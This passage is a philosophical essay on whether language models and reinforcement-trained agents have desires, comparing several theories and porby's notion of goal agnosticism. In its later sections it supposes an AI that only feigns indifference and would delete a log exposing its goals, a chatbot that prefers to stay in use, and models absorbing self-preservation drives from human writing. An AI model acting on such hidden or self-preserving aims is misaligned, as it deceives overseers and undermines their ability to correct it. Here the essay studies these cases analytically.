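Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the view to chatbots and find the evidence mixed. They don't think producing mostly text rules out desires, since a person whose whole life took place in text could obviously have them. They are impressed by coding agents, which break a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code and wants to satisfy the user's specification.

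On the other side, they point out that the user supplies the goal, that current agents begin each session without memories of the last one, and that the agents' behavior comes from pretraining, later training and instructions with no clear order of priority among them. The first point seems weak, because employees also get most of their work goals from someone else. The second would be weaker for an agent whose scaffold keeps notes between sessions.

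Some regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that a model wants things. A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behavior, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. One reply is that every session produces a new agent, so the agent in one session can want to write a poem and the agent in the next can want to win at chess. The forum post *Tools agents and sycophantic things* similarly treats each conversation as a separate thing to interpret, but only for practical purposes, and makes no claim about whether the model has a mind. The other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behavior, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

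The second reply is useful only if we can use it to predict which answer the model will give. Almost any answer can be explained afterwards as an attempt to please someone, just as a rock's behavior can be explained as a love of lying still. The first reply does better on this test, because "it wants to win this game" does help to predict the next move. But it attributes the desires to individual sessions, so it doesn't support the idea that the model wants anything across all of them.

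Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks a narrower question about whether chatbots talk for the kinds of reasons people do. People ask questions, for example, because they want to know something and think the hearer may be able to tell them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that chatbots have such motives. Companies train chatbots using reward models, which are programs that score particular replies in particular dialogues according to the combined preferences of paid raters. These scores may have nothing to do with changing what the current user believes. The paper therefore concludes that chatbots "may well lack common-sense expressive desires and intentions", although it defends the idea that their words have meaning. An interpretationist could answer that the scoring method doesn't matter if "it wants me to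 understand" predicts what the chatbot will write next.

### Shopping lists and dispositions

In the 1950s the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, the basket is wrong, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the notes are wrong. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's notes because it is supposed to change to match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because the world is supposed to change to match it.

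In the 1980s Michael Smith turned this picture into a claim about dispositions. A belief that it is raining tends to disappear when the person sees that it isn't, while a desire for rain tends to persist and disposes her to make rain if she knows a way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a closely related definition by Robert Stalnaker, on which desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The last condition allows for mistakes, such as that of a man who wants sweet tea and puts salt in it, thinking it is sugar.

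One attraction of the view is that it accounts for the many desires people never get a chance to act on, since a disposition can exist without ever showing itself, as a glass can be fragile and never break. The view also places few requirements on what a thing is made of. *AI Wellbeing* goes through theories of belief and desire in order of how much internal structure they require. It argues that language agents, which combine a language model with software for memory and planning, can have both beliefs and desires on almost all of these theories.

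Two old thought experiments suggest that a disposition to act is neither sufficient nor necessary for wanting something. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and sees no point in what he is doing. On the simplest version of the dispositional view, he wants the radios on, but many people think he has a tic. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that are rooted to the ground and have no disposition to act at all. They watch the weather and hope for sunshine, so they seem to want something.

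Direction of fit gives clear results for the two simpler machines on the list. In the controller, the sensor reading changes to match the room, while the heater changes the room to match the setting. Loosely speaking, the reading is a tiny belief and the setting is a tiny desire. If a pretrained model predicts a happy ending and the heroine then dies in the text, its predictions change to fit the text, as beliefs change to fit evidence. Nothing about this change suggests that the model had a desire for her to live.

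### Desire as a reward system

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argued that the dispositional view mistakes an effect of desire for desire itself. People who want something tend to pursue it, enjoy getting it and learn from getting it. Schroeder held that the connection with learning is what makes a state a desire, and that action and pleasure are its usual consequences.

On his theory, wanting something for its own sake means that one's mental representation of it counts as a reward, which is to say that it helps produce a signal that strengthens whatever the brain was doing beforehand. If a girl wants her grandmother to visit, seeing her grandmother at the door helps produce such a signal. In people, cells that release dopamine carry much of this signal. The theory handles both thought experiments well. Strawson's weather watchers can want sunshine if sunshine acts as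 a reward for them, and Quinn's man wants the radios on only if their being on is a reward for him.

The theory has the awkward implication that someone on her way to dinner would stop wanting it if her reward learning suddenly stopped. If a drug switched off the reward signal and changed nothing else, she would presumably keep walking to the restaurant, and most of us would say that she still wanted dinner.

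Language models trained by reinforcement learning raise this problem. While a company is training a model to repair software, a separate program may run the tests and calculate the score, so the model's own representation of working code need not contribute to the reward signal. Some designs, called actor-critic, include a component that learns to estimate future reward and whose estimates help determine the learning signal. Schroeder's theory applies more readily to these designs, provided the system can also represent the thing it is supposed to want. But once the company freezes the network and releases it, there is no longer a reward signal for a representation to contribute to.

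### Goals from the right kind of learning

Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) also looks to reinforcement learning, but to its history. It starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behavior governed by thought. On this theory, a bird's peck at a red pellet is an action if some state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets and the bird learned to peck in that state partly because of that correlation. Butlin objects that an image classifier meets the same conditions. AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, learned to output "panda" when its internal activity correlated with pictures of pandas, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

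He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. The system has to learn to produce some outputs because of what they make possible later. One method that does this is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

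Here *R* is the reward just received, γ is a number that discounts later rewards, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

Suppose a robot can either press a button, which earns 1 point, or pick up a key, which earns nothing, and then open a door, which earns 10 points. Pressing the button or opening the door ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity each correction removes the whole error. The first time the robot opens the door, the error is 10 + 0 − 0, so the estimate for opening the door becomes 10. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so the estimate for picking up the key becomes 9. From then on, the robot prefers the key to the button, even though picking up the key earns no points itself, because training has raised the key's estimate to reflect the points it leads to.

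Pretraining contains nothing like this, because the model's guesses never affect what it reads afterwards. Butlin admits that the way people use these models obscures this fact. When a model writes a whole page, each word becomes part of its next input, so planning ahead would help. But the model had no opportunity to learn to plan ahead from pretraining.

For Butlin, whether a system is an agent depends on how its learning is structured, not on what the method is called. Programs that learn which of several slot machines pays best are standard textbook examples of reinforcement learning, but he says they aren't generally agents, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation they face next. By the same reasoning, reinforcement that scored a text predictor on each prediction separately would not give it goals. This reasoning doesn't rule out goals for a model that learns to repair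 software over hundreds of steps, because its early steps change what it sees later and the training scores the result of the whole sequence.

The argument for including history is that it supplies a standard of success. A heart can fail at pumping blood because hearts exist as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Butlin thinks reinforcement learning does something similar for a whole system, so that its individual outputs can succeed or fail as contributions to a goal. He also counts a frozen network as an agent for this reason, since its outputs still come from the right kind of process even if it will never learn again.

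A drawback of Butlin's account is that two systems can behave identically and yet differ in whether they have goals. One could record everything that a reinforcement-trained program does and use supervised learning to train another program to copy it. Butlin says that the copy isn't an agent. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. The distinction doesn't help anyone predict what the copy will do next, and Soares's test would be more useful for that. Butlin says that his account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. The abstract of his *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* treats the kind of agency his account describes as minimal, and suggests that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead may have a further kind, close to acting for reasons.

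### Whether it would have acted differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They contrast a firm that sets its price to maximize profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would choose a different price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

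Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, then moves that way with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30.

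Now an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two numbers swap, and the mouse starts to choose left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed on the right but the ice got bad enough to make the mouse slip three times out of four. In a further experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse stops caring how the ice works. This shows that the mouse wanted to reach a particular square only as a means of getting the cheese.

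This approach avoids a weakness in counting bits. Kenton and colleagues point out that a very simple system may have only two possible behaviors, which leaves nothing for a goal to compress. They also object that compression depends only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent because the rock happens to be the ideal size. Changing the pipe distinguishes the rock from a system that would have responded to the change.

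Kenton and colleagues apply the test to thermostats. A thermostat is not an agent by itself, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before and the room would keep getting colder. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, since the training process would adapt to a different environment but the finished policy generally would not.

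Language models complicate this. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because one can easily tell a human, in ordinary language, that an action now has different consequences. One can also tell a language model, for example by writing in a prompt that the "delete" command now saves files and the "save" command deletes them. If a frozen model changes what it does in response, it has adapted without retraining and would be an agent by the same standard as the human.

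A commenter on the forum version of *Discovering Agents* objects that most readers think of agents as physical things and will find it strange to call a thermostat plus its history an agent. The commenter adds that people can change a whole policy in response to a single event, which makes it harder to distinguish a system's standing rules from its particular choices. The forum version acknowledges that whether something counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeler includes.

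### The verdicts

Butlin and Kenton and colleagues rule on some of the five cases themselves. The other entries apply each account's test to the case.

| Account | Rock | Heating controller | Pretrained language model | Model trained by reinforcement to finish tasks | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| porby: preference about the outside world | No | Yes | No, but perhaps together with a prompt | Probably, together with a task; alone, unclear | Yes |
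| Soares: reaching an outcome despite obstacles | No | Barely | A little, as in chess | Yes, as far as it gets past obstacles | Yes |
| Dennett: desires predict it well | No | Barely | Disputed | Probably, within a session | Yes |
| Smith: disposition to make the world fit | No | Yes, if a sensor reading is a belief | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Schroeder: reward system | No | No | No | Possibly in training, probably not afterwards | Yes |
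| Butlin: learning sensitive to later effects | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: would have adapted | No | Alone, no; with its designers, yes | Only if it can adapt through its prompt | Yes if told of the change; otherwise only with its training | Yes |

The accounts disagree most about the heating controller. It keeps pushing the room toward one temperature, which is enough for porby, but it has never learned anything, which rules it out for Schroeder and Butlin. The entry for Dennett is "barely" because attributing a desire to the controller adds so little. "On below 20, off above" already describes it briefly and completely. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" is no shorter, and it gives worse predictions in unusual conditions because it leads us to expect the controller to compensate for a rewired heater. For anyone who finds it absurd that the controller wants anything,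 this is a better reason than the fact that it is made of metal.

The accounts disagree less about the pretrained model than they seem to. Under a chess prompt, "it wants to win" predicts the model's moves well, and the model overcomes whatever the opponent does, so Soares's and Dennett's accounts give some support for saying it wants to win. The same model plays badly if the prompt begins with two beginners' names. People who say the model wants to win are usually talking about the model during one game, while those who deny it are usually talking about the model across all its prompts. Butlin's denial is firmer because it would hold even if the model always played to win.

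Schroeder and Butlin both build their accounts on reinforcement learning, but they disagree about the reinforcement-trained model. Schroeder's theory depends on what a representation does now, and in a frozen network it no longer produces any learning. Butlin's depends on how the system came to behave as it does, which freezing the network doesn't change. Butlin's answer seems more natural here, since a model that backs out of a failed repair and tries another way looks no less purposeful because its developers have stopped training it. But if that is the reason for preferring his answer, it rests on behavior and would apply equally to the supervised copy, which he excludes. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Butlin's forthcoming chapter "Desire in AI" suggests using AI cases in this way, to judge proposed conditions for desire as well as the systems themselves.

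The accounts also require different evidence. Someone who can only prompt a model and watch it can apply porby's, Soares's and Dennett's tests, and in most cases Smith's. Schroeder's theory requires examining what produces the learning signal and whether the system's own representations contribute to it. Butlin's requires the training history, which companies often keep private. The causal test requires changing what the system's actions do and seeing whether its behavior changes too. Applying that test to a system together with its creation process may require retraining the system.

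### Whether wanting requires feeling

None of the seven accounts, at least in its usual form, requires feeling. Soares sets the question aside. Lederman and Mahowald sharply distinguish interpretationism from views on which beliefs and desires require consciousness. Schroeder treats pleasure as something that normally accompanies desire. Butlin notes that humans experience emotions but doesn't think this is essential to being an agent.

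The dispositional view comes in two versions, which *AI Wellbeing* calls narrow and wide. On the narrow version, only dispositions to act and the like matter. On the wide version, wanting something also involves dispositions to feel, such as a disposition to be pleased when it happens. The wide version is more plausible than requiring a feeling at every moment, because a mother who is asleep still wants her children to be safe. If the wide version is right and current language models feel nothing, none of them wants anything, however many obstacles they overcome. Some philosophers go further and identify desire with a tendency to feel pleasure at the thought of the thing desired.

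Others try to distinguish having a goal from caring about it. The abstract of a talk on *Desire homuncularism* proposes that complex desires about the world must be built from simpler ones. Systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and perhaps today's language models, seem to lack this structure, and so don't "really care" about what they pursue. The abstract suggests that a system indifferent to its own goals would be more like a tool.

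Another talk, *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire*, starts from the fact that many philosophers count only "genuine" desires toward welfare, and don't think satisfying a compulsion makes anyone's life go better. If genuine desires have to be connected with conscious experience and other desires don't, then a system without consciousness could want things and still have no welfare to protect. Its wants would still matter just as much to someone worried about what it will do.

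## Whether one can want what is already the case

The commenter who asked porby about thermostats also noticed that, under porby's usage, if wanting something has to differ from already being that way, perhaps nobody can want the world to be as it is. porby disagreed, replying that an agent can have unconditional preferences about states of the world that already hold, and that "a maximizer doesn't stop being a maximizer if it's maximizing."

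Goal agnosticism, as porby defines it, depends on a system being able to want what is already the case. If a preference ended whenever the world matched it, a system that wanted the lights on would be goal agnostic while they were on and stop being so when a bulb failed. But porby's definition rules out preferences that hold under every input, including inputs where the preference is already satisfied.

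### The digits of pi

The commenter then proposed a harder case, in which we want to know as many digits of pi as possible. We could call our curiosity about the next digit a continuing state, which would make it a way of being and not a goal in porby's sense. Or we could say that nobody has all the digits yet, so there is still something to want. porby said that wanting to know the digits was definitely a goal, and that an agent with this goal wants something and isn't goal agnostic.

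He didn't say why, but his usage suggests a reason. The number of digits people know depends on what is in books, disks and memories, most of them outside the agent. An agent that cared about this number would have a reason to buy faster computers, and would still have that reason after buying them.

The example doesn't settle the commenter's first question, because the digits never run out. An agent that knows *n* of them can always do better by learning one more, so it is maximizing only in the sense that it keeps increasing the number it knows. For a preference to match the world already, we need a goal that can be fully met, such as having the first thousand digits on file. An agent can download those in a minute and then has nothing left to gain. People disagree about whether it still wants the digits at that point or is just glad to have them.

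### Socrates, Hobbes and the death of desire

Plato gives the classic argument that one cannot want what is already the case. In the *Symposium* (English text in the Perseus online library), Socrates asks the poet Agathon whether a strong man could wish to be strong. Agathon has already agreed that we desire only what we lack, so he has to say no. Socrates then raises the obvious objection that healthy people do say they want to be healthy. He replies that they already have their health "whether they wish it or not", so wishing for it would be idle. He says they want to be healthy in the future as well, which they don't have yet.

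Thomas Hobbes drew a similar line in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 6 he says that desire and love are the same thing, but that we call it desire when the object is absent and usually love when it is present. In chapter 11 he says that people seek more and more power partly because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have.

Lauria (2017), in *The ‘Guise of the Ought-to-Be’*, calls the general idea the "death of desire principle" and counts Plato, Aquinas, Descartes, Hobbes, Locke and Sartre among those who held it. In his example, Sam stands in front of Niagara Falls and says he wants to see the falls. His companion is baffled, because Sam is already seeing them. Sam might want to go on seeing them, but Lauria counts that as a different desire.

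Lauria's principle is about what a person believes to be the case, while Socrates talks about what the person actually has. The two have different implications when someone is mistaken. For example, a woman whose lottery ticket won an hour ago, but who hasn't heard, already has a winning ticket. Socrates' wording implies that she can't desire one, while Lauria's allows her to go on hoping until she hears. Lauria's version is more useful for machines, since a machine can respond only to information from its sensors and records.

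Lauria uses the principle to argue against two theories of desire. The first says that to desire something is to see it as good. This makes it hard to explain why Sam's desire should end, because he presumably thinks as well of the view as he did in the car. The second says that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. This seems to explain why desires end, since nobody sets out to bring about what she believes has already happened. Lauria's counterexample is an Othello who has just drunk a gin and tonic and believes he can travel back in time. He is still disposed to drink the same one if he goes back, but Lauria thinks he no longer desires it. Lauria's own view is that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. If Sam ought to answer a question, the obligation ends once he has answered, and Lauria thinks desires end in the same way.

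Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, objects that most norms don't work this way. A rule against smoking in class still stands when nobody is smoking. Lauria concedes at least apparent exceptions. For example, a person can desire to treat others with respect while believing that she does, and he says the same goes for any desire about a general or undated state of affairs. This is a large concession, because many goals people might give a machine are undated, such as keeping a room warm or a lamp lit.

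Pineda-Oliva accepts the principle and tries to fit the undated cases into it. If someone wants a long and healthy life and has had one so far, he says her desire is "being satisfied" but isn't satisfied yet. This works for a life, which eventually ends, but less well for respect. Someone who wants to treat people with respect will never finish doing so, so on this account her desire can go on "being satisfied" forever without ever being satisfied.

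Some standard definitions of desire don't mention absence. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) includes a pleasure-based theory, on which desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. On this theory, Sam's delight at the railing is evidence of his desire. Ordinary usage also supports Sam, since people say "I have the job I want" without meaning that they would like another one.

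### Lack, ranking and restoring

Much of this disagreement comes from three readings of "want", which agree in most everyday cases:

- Lack: someone wants a state only if it doesn't hold, or only if she believes that it doesn't.
- Ranking: someone wants a state if she ranks it above its absence, whether or not it holds.
- Restoring: someone wants a state if she is disposed to bring it about whenever it fails.

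All three readings imply that a hiker on her way to a waterfall wants to see it. Once she is standing in front of it, she no longer lacks the view, but she still ranks it above a view of the parking lot, and she would step around anyone who blocked it. So she still wants the view under the ranking and restoring readings, but not under the lack reading.

Ranking and restoring can also occur without each other. A man who is glad that his grandfather survived a war ranks that outcome far above the alternative, but he isn't disposed to do anything about it, because it is already settled. An overheated body reliably restores its temperature by sweating, even when the person is asleep and isn't ranking temperatures at all. The commenter suggested to porby that human wishes in general might come from a set of internal thermostats, which would make the restoring reading the basic one.

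porby's remark about maximizers uses the ranking reading. Pineda-Oliva thinks that ranking is too weak to count as desire, because someone forced to choose between two things he dislikes may prefer one without desiring either. A patient can rank a cold above the flu and want neither. His target is the philosopher Graham Oddie, who distinguishes "thin" desires from "prospective" ones. A thin desire is just a preference for a state over its absence, and it can survive the knowledge that the state holds. A prospective desire adds some uncertainty about whether the state holds or will hold, and Oddie says that only prospective desires lead to action. Pineda-Oliva complains that this makes the death of desire true by definition. That may be so, but uncertainty is also what gets an agent with a fulfilled preference to do something.

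### A lamp that might go out

Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to a lamp being lit at dawn and 0 to it being unlit, and the lamp's state before then doesn't matter. The lamp is on now. It has a 5 percent chance of failing overnight, and for now assume that nobody can relight it. The agent can take a precaution, such as tightening the bulb, that cuts the chance of failure to 1 percent but subtracts 0.01 from the outcome's value.

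If the agent does nothing, its expected utility is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. If it tightens the bulb, its expected utility is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 − 0.01 = 0.98. It therefore tightens the bulb, even though the lamp was already on, as the agent preferred.

In general, a precaution that lowers the chance of failure from *p* to *q* is worth taking if the agent gives up less than *p* − *q* for it. Here the agent would give up as much as 0.04. If the lamp could not fail, *p* would be 0 and no precaution would be worth anything.

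The incentive can grow quickly with time. Suppose the agent assigns a value of 1 to each of the next thirty dawns on which the lamp is lit, and that a failed lamp stays dark. Without the precaution, it can expect about 14.9 lit dawns. If it takes the precaution every night, it can expect about 25.8, and the precautions subtract at most 0.30 from the total value. An agent with a modest desire for something it already has may thus have a good reason to work every night for a month to keep it.

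Socrates could accept this arithmetic. He would say that the agent wants the lamp to be lit at dawn, and that dawn hasn't come. porby would say that the agent prefers a lit lamp and already has one. Both would predict the same behavior, so as long as a preference concerns the future, it makes little practical difference whether we call it a want for something absent or a preference for something present.

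The restoring reading makes a different prediction if a failed lamp is easy to relight. Suppose the agent can relight it at once, losing only 0.1 in utility. If the agent waits, it loses 0.1 on the 5 percent of nights when the lamp fails, so its expected utility is 1 − 0.005 = 0.995. If it takes the precaution, its expected utility is 1 − 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.989. It therefore does better to leave the bulb alone and relight the lamp if it fails. Its preference for a lit lamp is as strong as before, but on most nights it does nothing.

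### Goals that a program never finishes

Programmers of software agents deal with the same distinction in practice. An achievement goal is a state to bring about, such as a cleaning robot being at its dock. The program works on the goal until it believes that the robot has arrived, and then deletes the goal. In 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized this in a theory of intention, in which an agent with an achievement goal believes that the goal isn't true yet. This condition is close to a formal statement of the death of desire principle.

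A maintenance goal is a state to keep, such as a battery charge above 20 percent. The program doesn't delete this goal when the battery is full. In a reactive design, the program checks the charge and does nothing until it falls below 20 percent. It then creates an achievement goal, to recharge, and drops that goal when the battery is full again. In a proactive design, if the program predicts that the next room will take more charge than the battery can spare, it sends the robot to the dock first. The lamp agent is proactive when relighting is impossible and reactive when relighting is easy.

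Someone who thinks we can want only what we lack could say that the robot wants to recharge only while the achievement goal exists, and that the maintenance goal is just a rule for producing wants. Pineda-Oliva says nearly the same about people who love chocolate. He thinks their love of chocolate is a disposition to form desires for chocolate, each of which ends when they eat some. He doesn't count the disposition itself as a desire, because it doesn't keep them eating. This way of talking is coherent, but an engineer predicting what the robot will do next week needs to know about the rule, whatever we call it, because the recharging goal may not exist today. porby's definition has to cover such rules too, so he is right to count fulfilled preferences.

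### A preference that nothing can undo

On porby's account, a goal-agnostic system has a preference, but only about which output it gives for its current input. Suppose a text predictor receives "the kettle is" and prefers to output a set of probabilities with "boiling" at the top. The preference is fulfilled as soon as it gives that output. Deleting the word or unplugging the kettle afterwards doesn't change the fact that the predictor gave that output for that input.

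The predictor is therefore like an agent whose lamp cannot go out. The chance that its fulfilled preference will stop being fulfilled is 0, so *p* − *q* is also 0, and the predictor has no reason to take precautions. By contrast, a system that preferred the page to keep saying "boiling" would have a reason to make backups.

Socrates' healthy man has his present health whether he wishes it or not, but he can still worry about whether he will be healthy next year. The predictor has no such worry unless it also cares how good its later outputs will be, which would be an additional, less harmless preference.

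This preference counts as a want on the ranking reading, because the system ranks this output above the others, but not on the restoring reading, because nothing can fail that the system could then restore.

On the lack reading, one could give a stranger answer, that the system wants to give its preferred output until it has done so. The output doesn't exist yet from when the input arrives until the computation ends, so for that fraction of a second the system is in the same position as Sam before he answers his question. A language model would have a brief desire for every token, but little would follow from these desires, because all the system does about them is finish the calculation.

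Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioral sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from wanting it in a more robust sense. The predictor has trouble meeting even the behavioral standard, because giving an output isn't an attempt to get it. One can still use the word "want" here, as one can say that a stone wants to fall. But people usually expect someone who wants a thing to go to some trouble to get or keep it, and using the word for a goal-agnostic system means giving up that expectation.

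### What doing nothing shows

On most nights, a lamp agent that can easily relight its lamp sits still, exactly as an agent that doesn't care about lamps would. As long as the lamp stays on, watching for longer doesn't help an observer tell which agent it is. If the observer starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely, and either agent would certainly sit still on such nights, then after a thousand of them the two possibilities are still equally likely.

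Turning off the lamp is far more informative. Suppose an agent that cares relights the lamp 90 percent of the time, and one that doesn't care never does. If the lamp comes back on, the observer knows the agent cares. If it stays off, the probability that the agent cares falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent (0.1 / (0.1 + 1)) after one night.

An agent that doesn't relight a lamp may still want it lit, because an agent can have a preference and fail to act on it. Its light sensor may be stuck, so it believes the lamp is on. It may have to give up something it values more to relight the lamp, or it may have no way to reach the switch. Lauria imagines a Romeo whose depression has destroyed his disposition to act, though he still wants Juliet to fare well. Pineda-Oliva doubts that this is conceivable. If Lauria is right, even an agent that knows the lamp is out and could easily relight it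 may want it lit and not relight it.

An agent's inactivity is sometimes evidence about what it wants, even when nothing has disturbed the current state. If the lamp is fragile, nobody can relight it, and tightening the bulb takes almost no effort, an agent that cares about the lamp should tighten the bulb. If it doesn't, that is evidence that it doesn't care. But the observer has to know how much effort the precaution takes and what the agent knows about the risk, and has to rule out that the agent is waiting for a failure it can easily repair.

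A system that wants what is already the case can behave just like InertBot, the system in porby's example that does nothing. If a bot in a locked room where nothing moves ranks the room's present state above every other, it will stay as still as InertBot until somebody opens the door and takes a chair. Similarly, a chatbot that preferred to stay in use would have that preference satisfied on every ordinary working day, and its ordinary conversations might look just like those of a chatbot without it.

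The observer also needs a separate disturbance to test each suspected preference. Turning off the lamp doesn't show whether the agent cares about the chair, so the observer has to choose which preferences are worth testing.

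## The difference between predicting well and wanting to predict well

A preference for predicting well is worth testing for in a text predictor. Two weather forecasters in London might have equally good records. One works out the chance of rain each morning and reports it. The other does the same, but she cares about her record, so she applies for a job in the Atacama Desert, where it almost never rains and she will hardly ever be wrong.

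In the comments under the *FAQ*, porby similarly distinguishes a system that performs Bayesian inference, updating probabilities as evidence comes in, from one that wants to perform it. He says the observable difference is instrumental behavior. A system that wants to perform Bayesian inference might try to do as much of it as possible, in the extreme case using up the universe, while a system that merely performs it has no reason to seek more. He adds that wanting to be goal agnostic would be less alarming, because a system could satisfy that want by modifying itself.

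### If the two always behave alike

The commenter who asked about thermostats wasn't convinced, and described two agents, one that is goal agnostic and one that wants to look goal agnostic. Both do nothing until someone asks for something, and then both comply. The first complies because it doesn't mind, and the second because it wants to look as if it doesn't mind. The commenter asked what observable difference there is between them.

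porby judges such agents only by how they behave in all circumstances. He conceded that, as he had been using the words, the observable difference between being and wanting to be is "pretty much tautological". He had reserved "wanting to be" for systems that take steps to bring something about, so it follows from his usage that an observer could in principle catch them taking steps.

This concession weakens his position less than it seems to. People with insomnia also sleep badly by definition, but a doctor can still find out whether a particular patient has insomnia. Whether a particular predictor takes steps to improve its later predictions is likewise a question of fact.

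The phrase "all circumstances" is also very demanding. The commenter's agents behave alike when someone makes a request. But an agent that wants to look goal agnostic has a reason to delete a log file containing evidence that it isn't, while an agent that is goal agnostic has none. If one would delete the file given the chance, the two differ, even if the chance never comes. If they would behave alike in every possible circumstance, the distinction is useless to anyone who worries about what they will do. It could still matter on an account like Butlin's, which depends on how a system learned its behavior.

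The most direct test of whether a text predictor wants to predict well is whether it gives a worse forecast now to make its later forecasts easier. porby thinks ordinary pretraining works against this.

### What training on fixed text rewards

A model that writes one token at a time can influence later text only by shifting the probabilities it gives for an earlier token. Suppose the next token is A or B with equal chance. The token after A is certain, but the token after B could be any of four equally likely tokens. A model that wanted later tokens to be easier to predict might give A a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

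With the honest forecast, the loss on the first token is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The expected loss on the second token is ½ × 0 + ½ × ln 4, which is also 0.693. If the model forecasts 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the expected loss on the first token rises to ½ × 0.105 + ½ × 2.303 = 1.204. In pretraining, the skewed forecast doesn't reduce the expected loss on the second token, which is still 0.693, because the text already exists and its first token is B half the time.

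The result changes if the forecast can influence the text. Suppose the training procedure still scores the first forecast against the real text, but then draws a token from the model's own forecast, continues the text from that token and rewards the model for a low total loss. The text now goes through B only a tenth of the time, and the expected later loss falls to 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.139.

| Forecast for A and B | First loss | Later loss, fixed text | Total, fixed text | Later loss, model's own token | Total, model's own token |
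|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 1.897 | 0.139 | 1.343 |

When training continues from the model's own token, steering lowers the total by about 0.04 nats. A milder shift, to a forecast of about 0.76 for A, would lower it by about 0.20 nats because it worsens the first forecast much less.

Both procedures train a predictor, but only one rewards steering. The *FAQ* makes the same contrast using the example of a predictor trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode. That predictor could learn to want good predictions. In ordinary pretraining, porby says, the training procedure measures only the harm from steering, not its value.

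This argument covers less than it may seem. In the transformer networks behind most language models, the loss on a later token also adjusts the network's calculations at earlier positions, because later positions reuse the results. So a model can learn to compute information early that will help with later predictions. But distorting an earlier forecast wouldn't reduce the later loss, because the rest of the training text doesn't depend on that forecast. In reinforcement learning on whole conversations or tasks, what comes later does depend on the model's earlier outputs.

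### Chess and antichess

A predictor that never steers events to make its predictions more accurate could still pick up some other goal from the people whose words it learned to predict. The *FAQ* addresses this with the example of a predictor that learns from one chess player and one antichess player, who tries to lose all her pieces.

Suppose half the games are chess and half are antichess, and that in a certain kind of position the chess player gives away her queen 1 percent of the time and the antichess player 90 percent of the time. A predictor that made the same forecast in both games would do best with 45.5 percent, for an average loss of about 0.69 nats. A predictor that first identifies the game can forecast 1 percent for chess and 90 percent for antichess, for an average loss of about 0.19 nats. Whenever the antichess player's preference for losing pieces influences a forecast for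 a chess game, the forecast gets worse and training weakens that influence, so the preference ends up shaping forecasts only for antichess games.

porby then adds go, all other games, players of every skill level, other human writing, computer programs and data logs from physical experiments. A preference that the predictor keeps under every input would have to suit all of these, and each addition leaves fewer candidates. By the time the data includes arbitrary programs, he thinks there are none left that concern the outside world.

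The argument works best for preferences on which people differ. If each of a hundred sources had an independent 90 percent chance of sharing some preference, the chance that all hundred shared it would be about 1 in 38,000. But human preferences aren't independent, and nearly everyone who writes wants to stay alive. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think it plausible that training a model to imitate what people write also leads it to imitate human drives, including self-preservation.

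A wish to survive would not help a model predict a temperature log, so training on such logs should keep the wish out of those predictions. The model could still act on the wish whenever the text has a speaker. That preference would be conditional, so porby's ban would permit it, even though the condition would hold in nearly every conversation with the model.

### Coherence without a goal in the world

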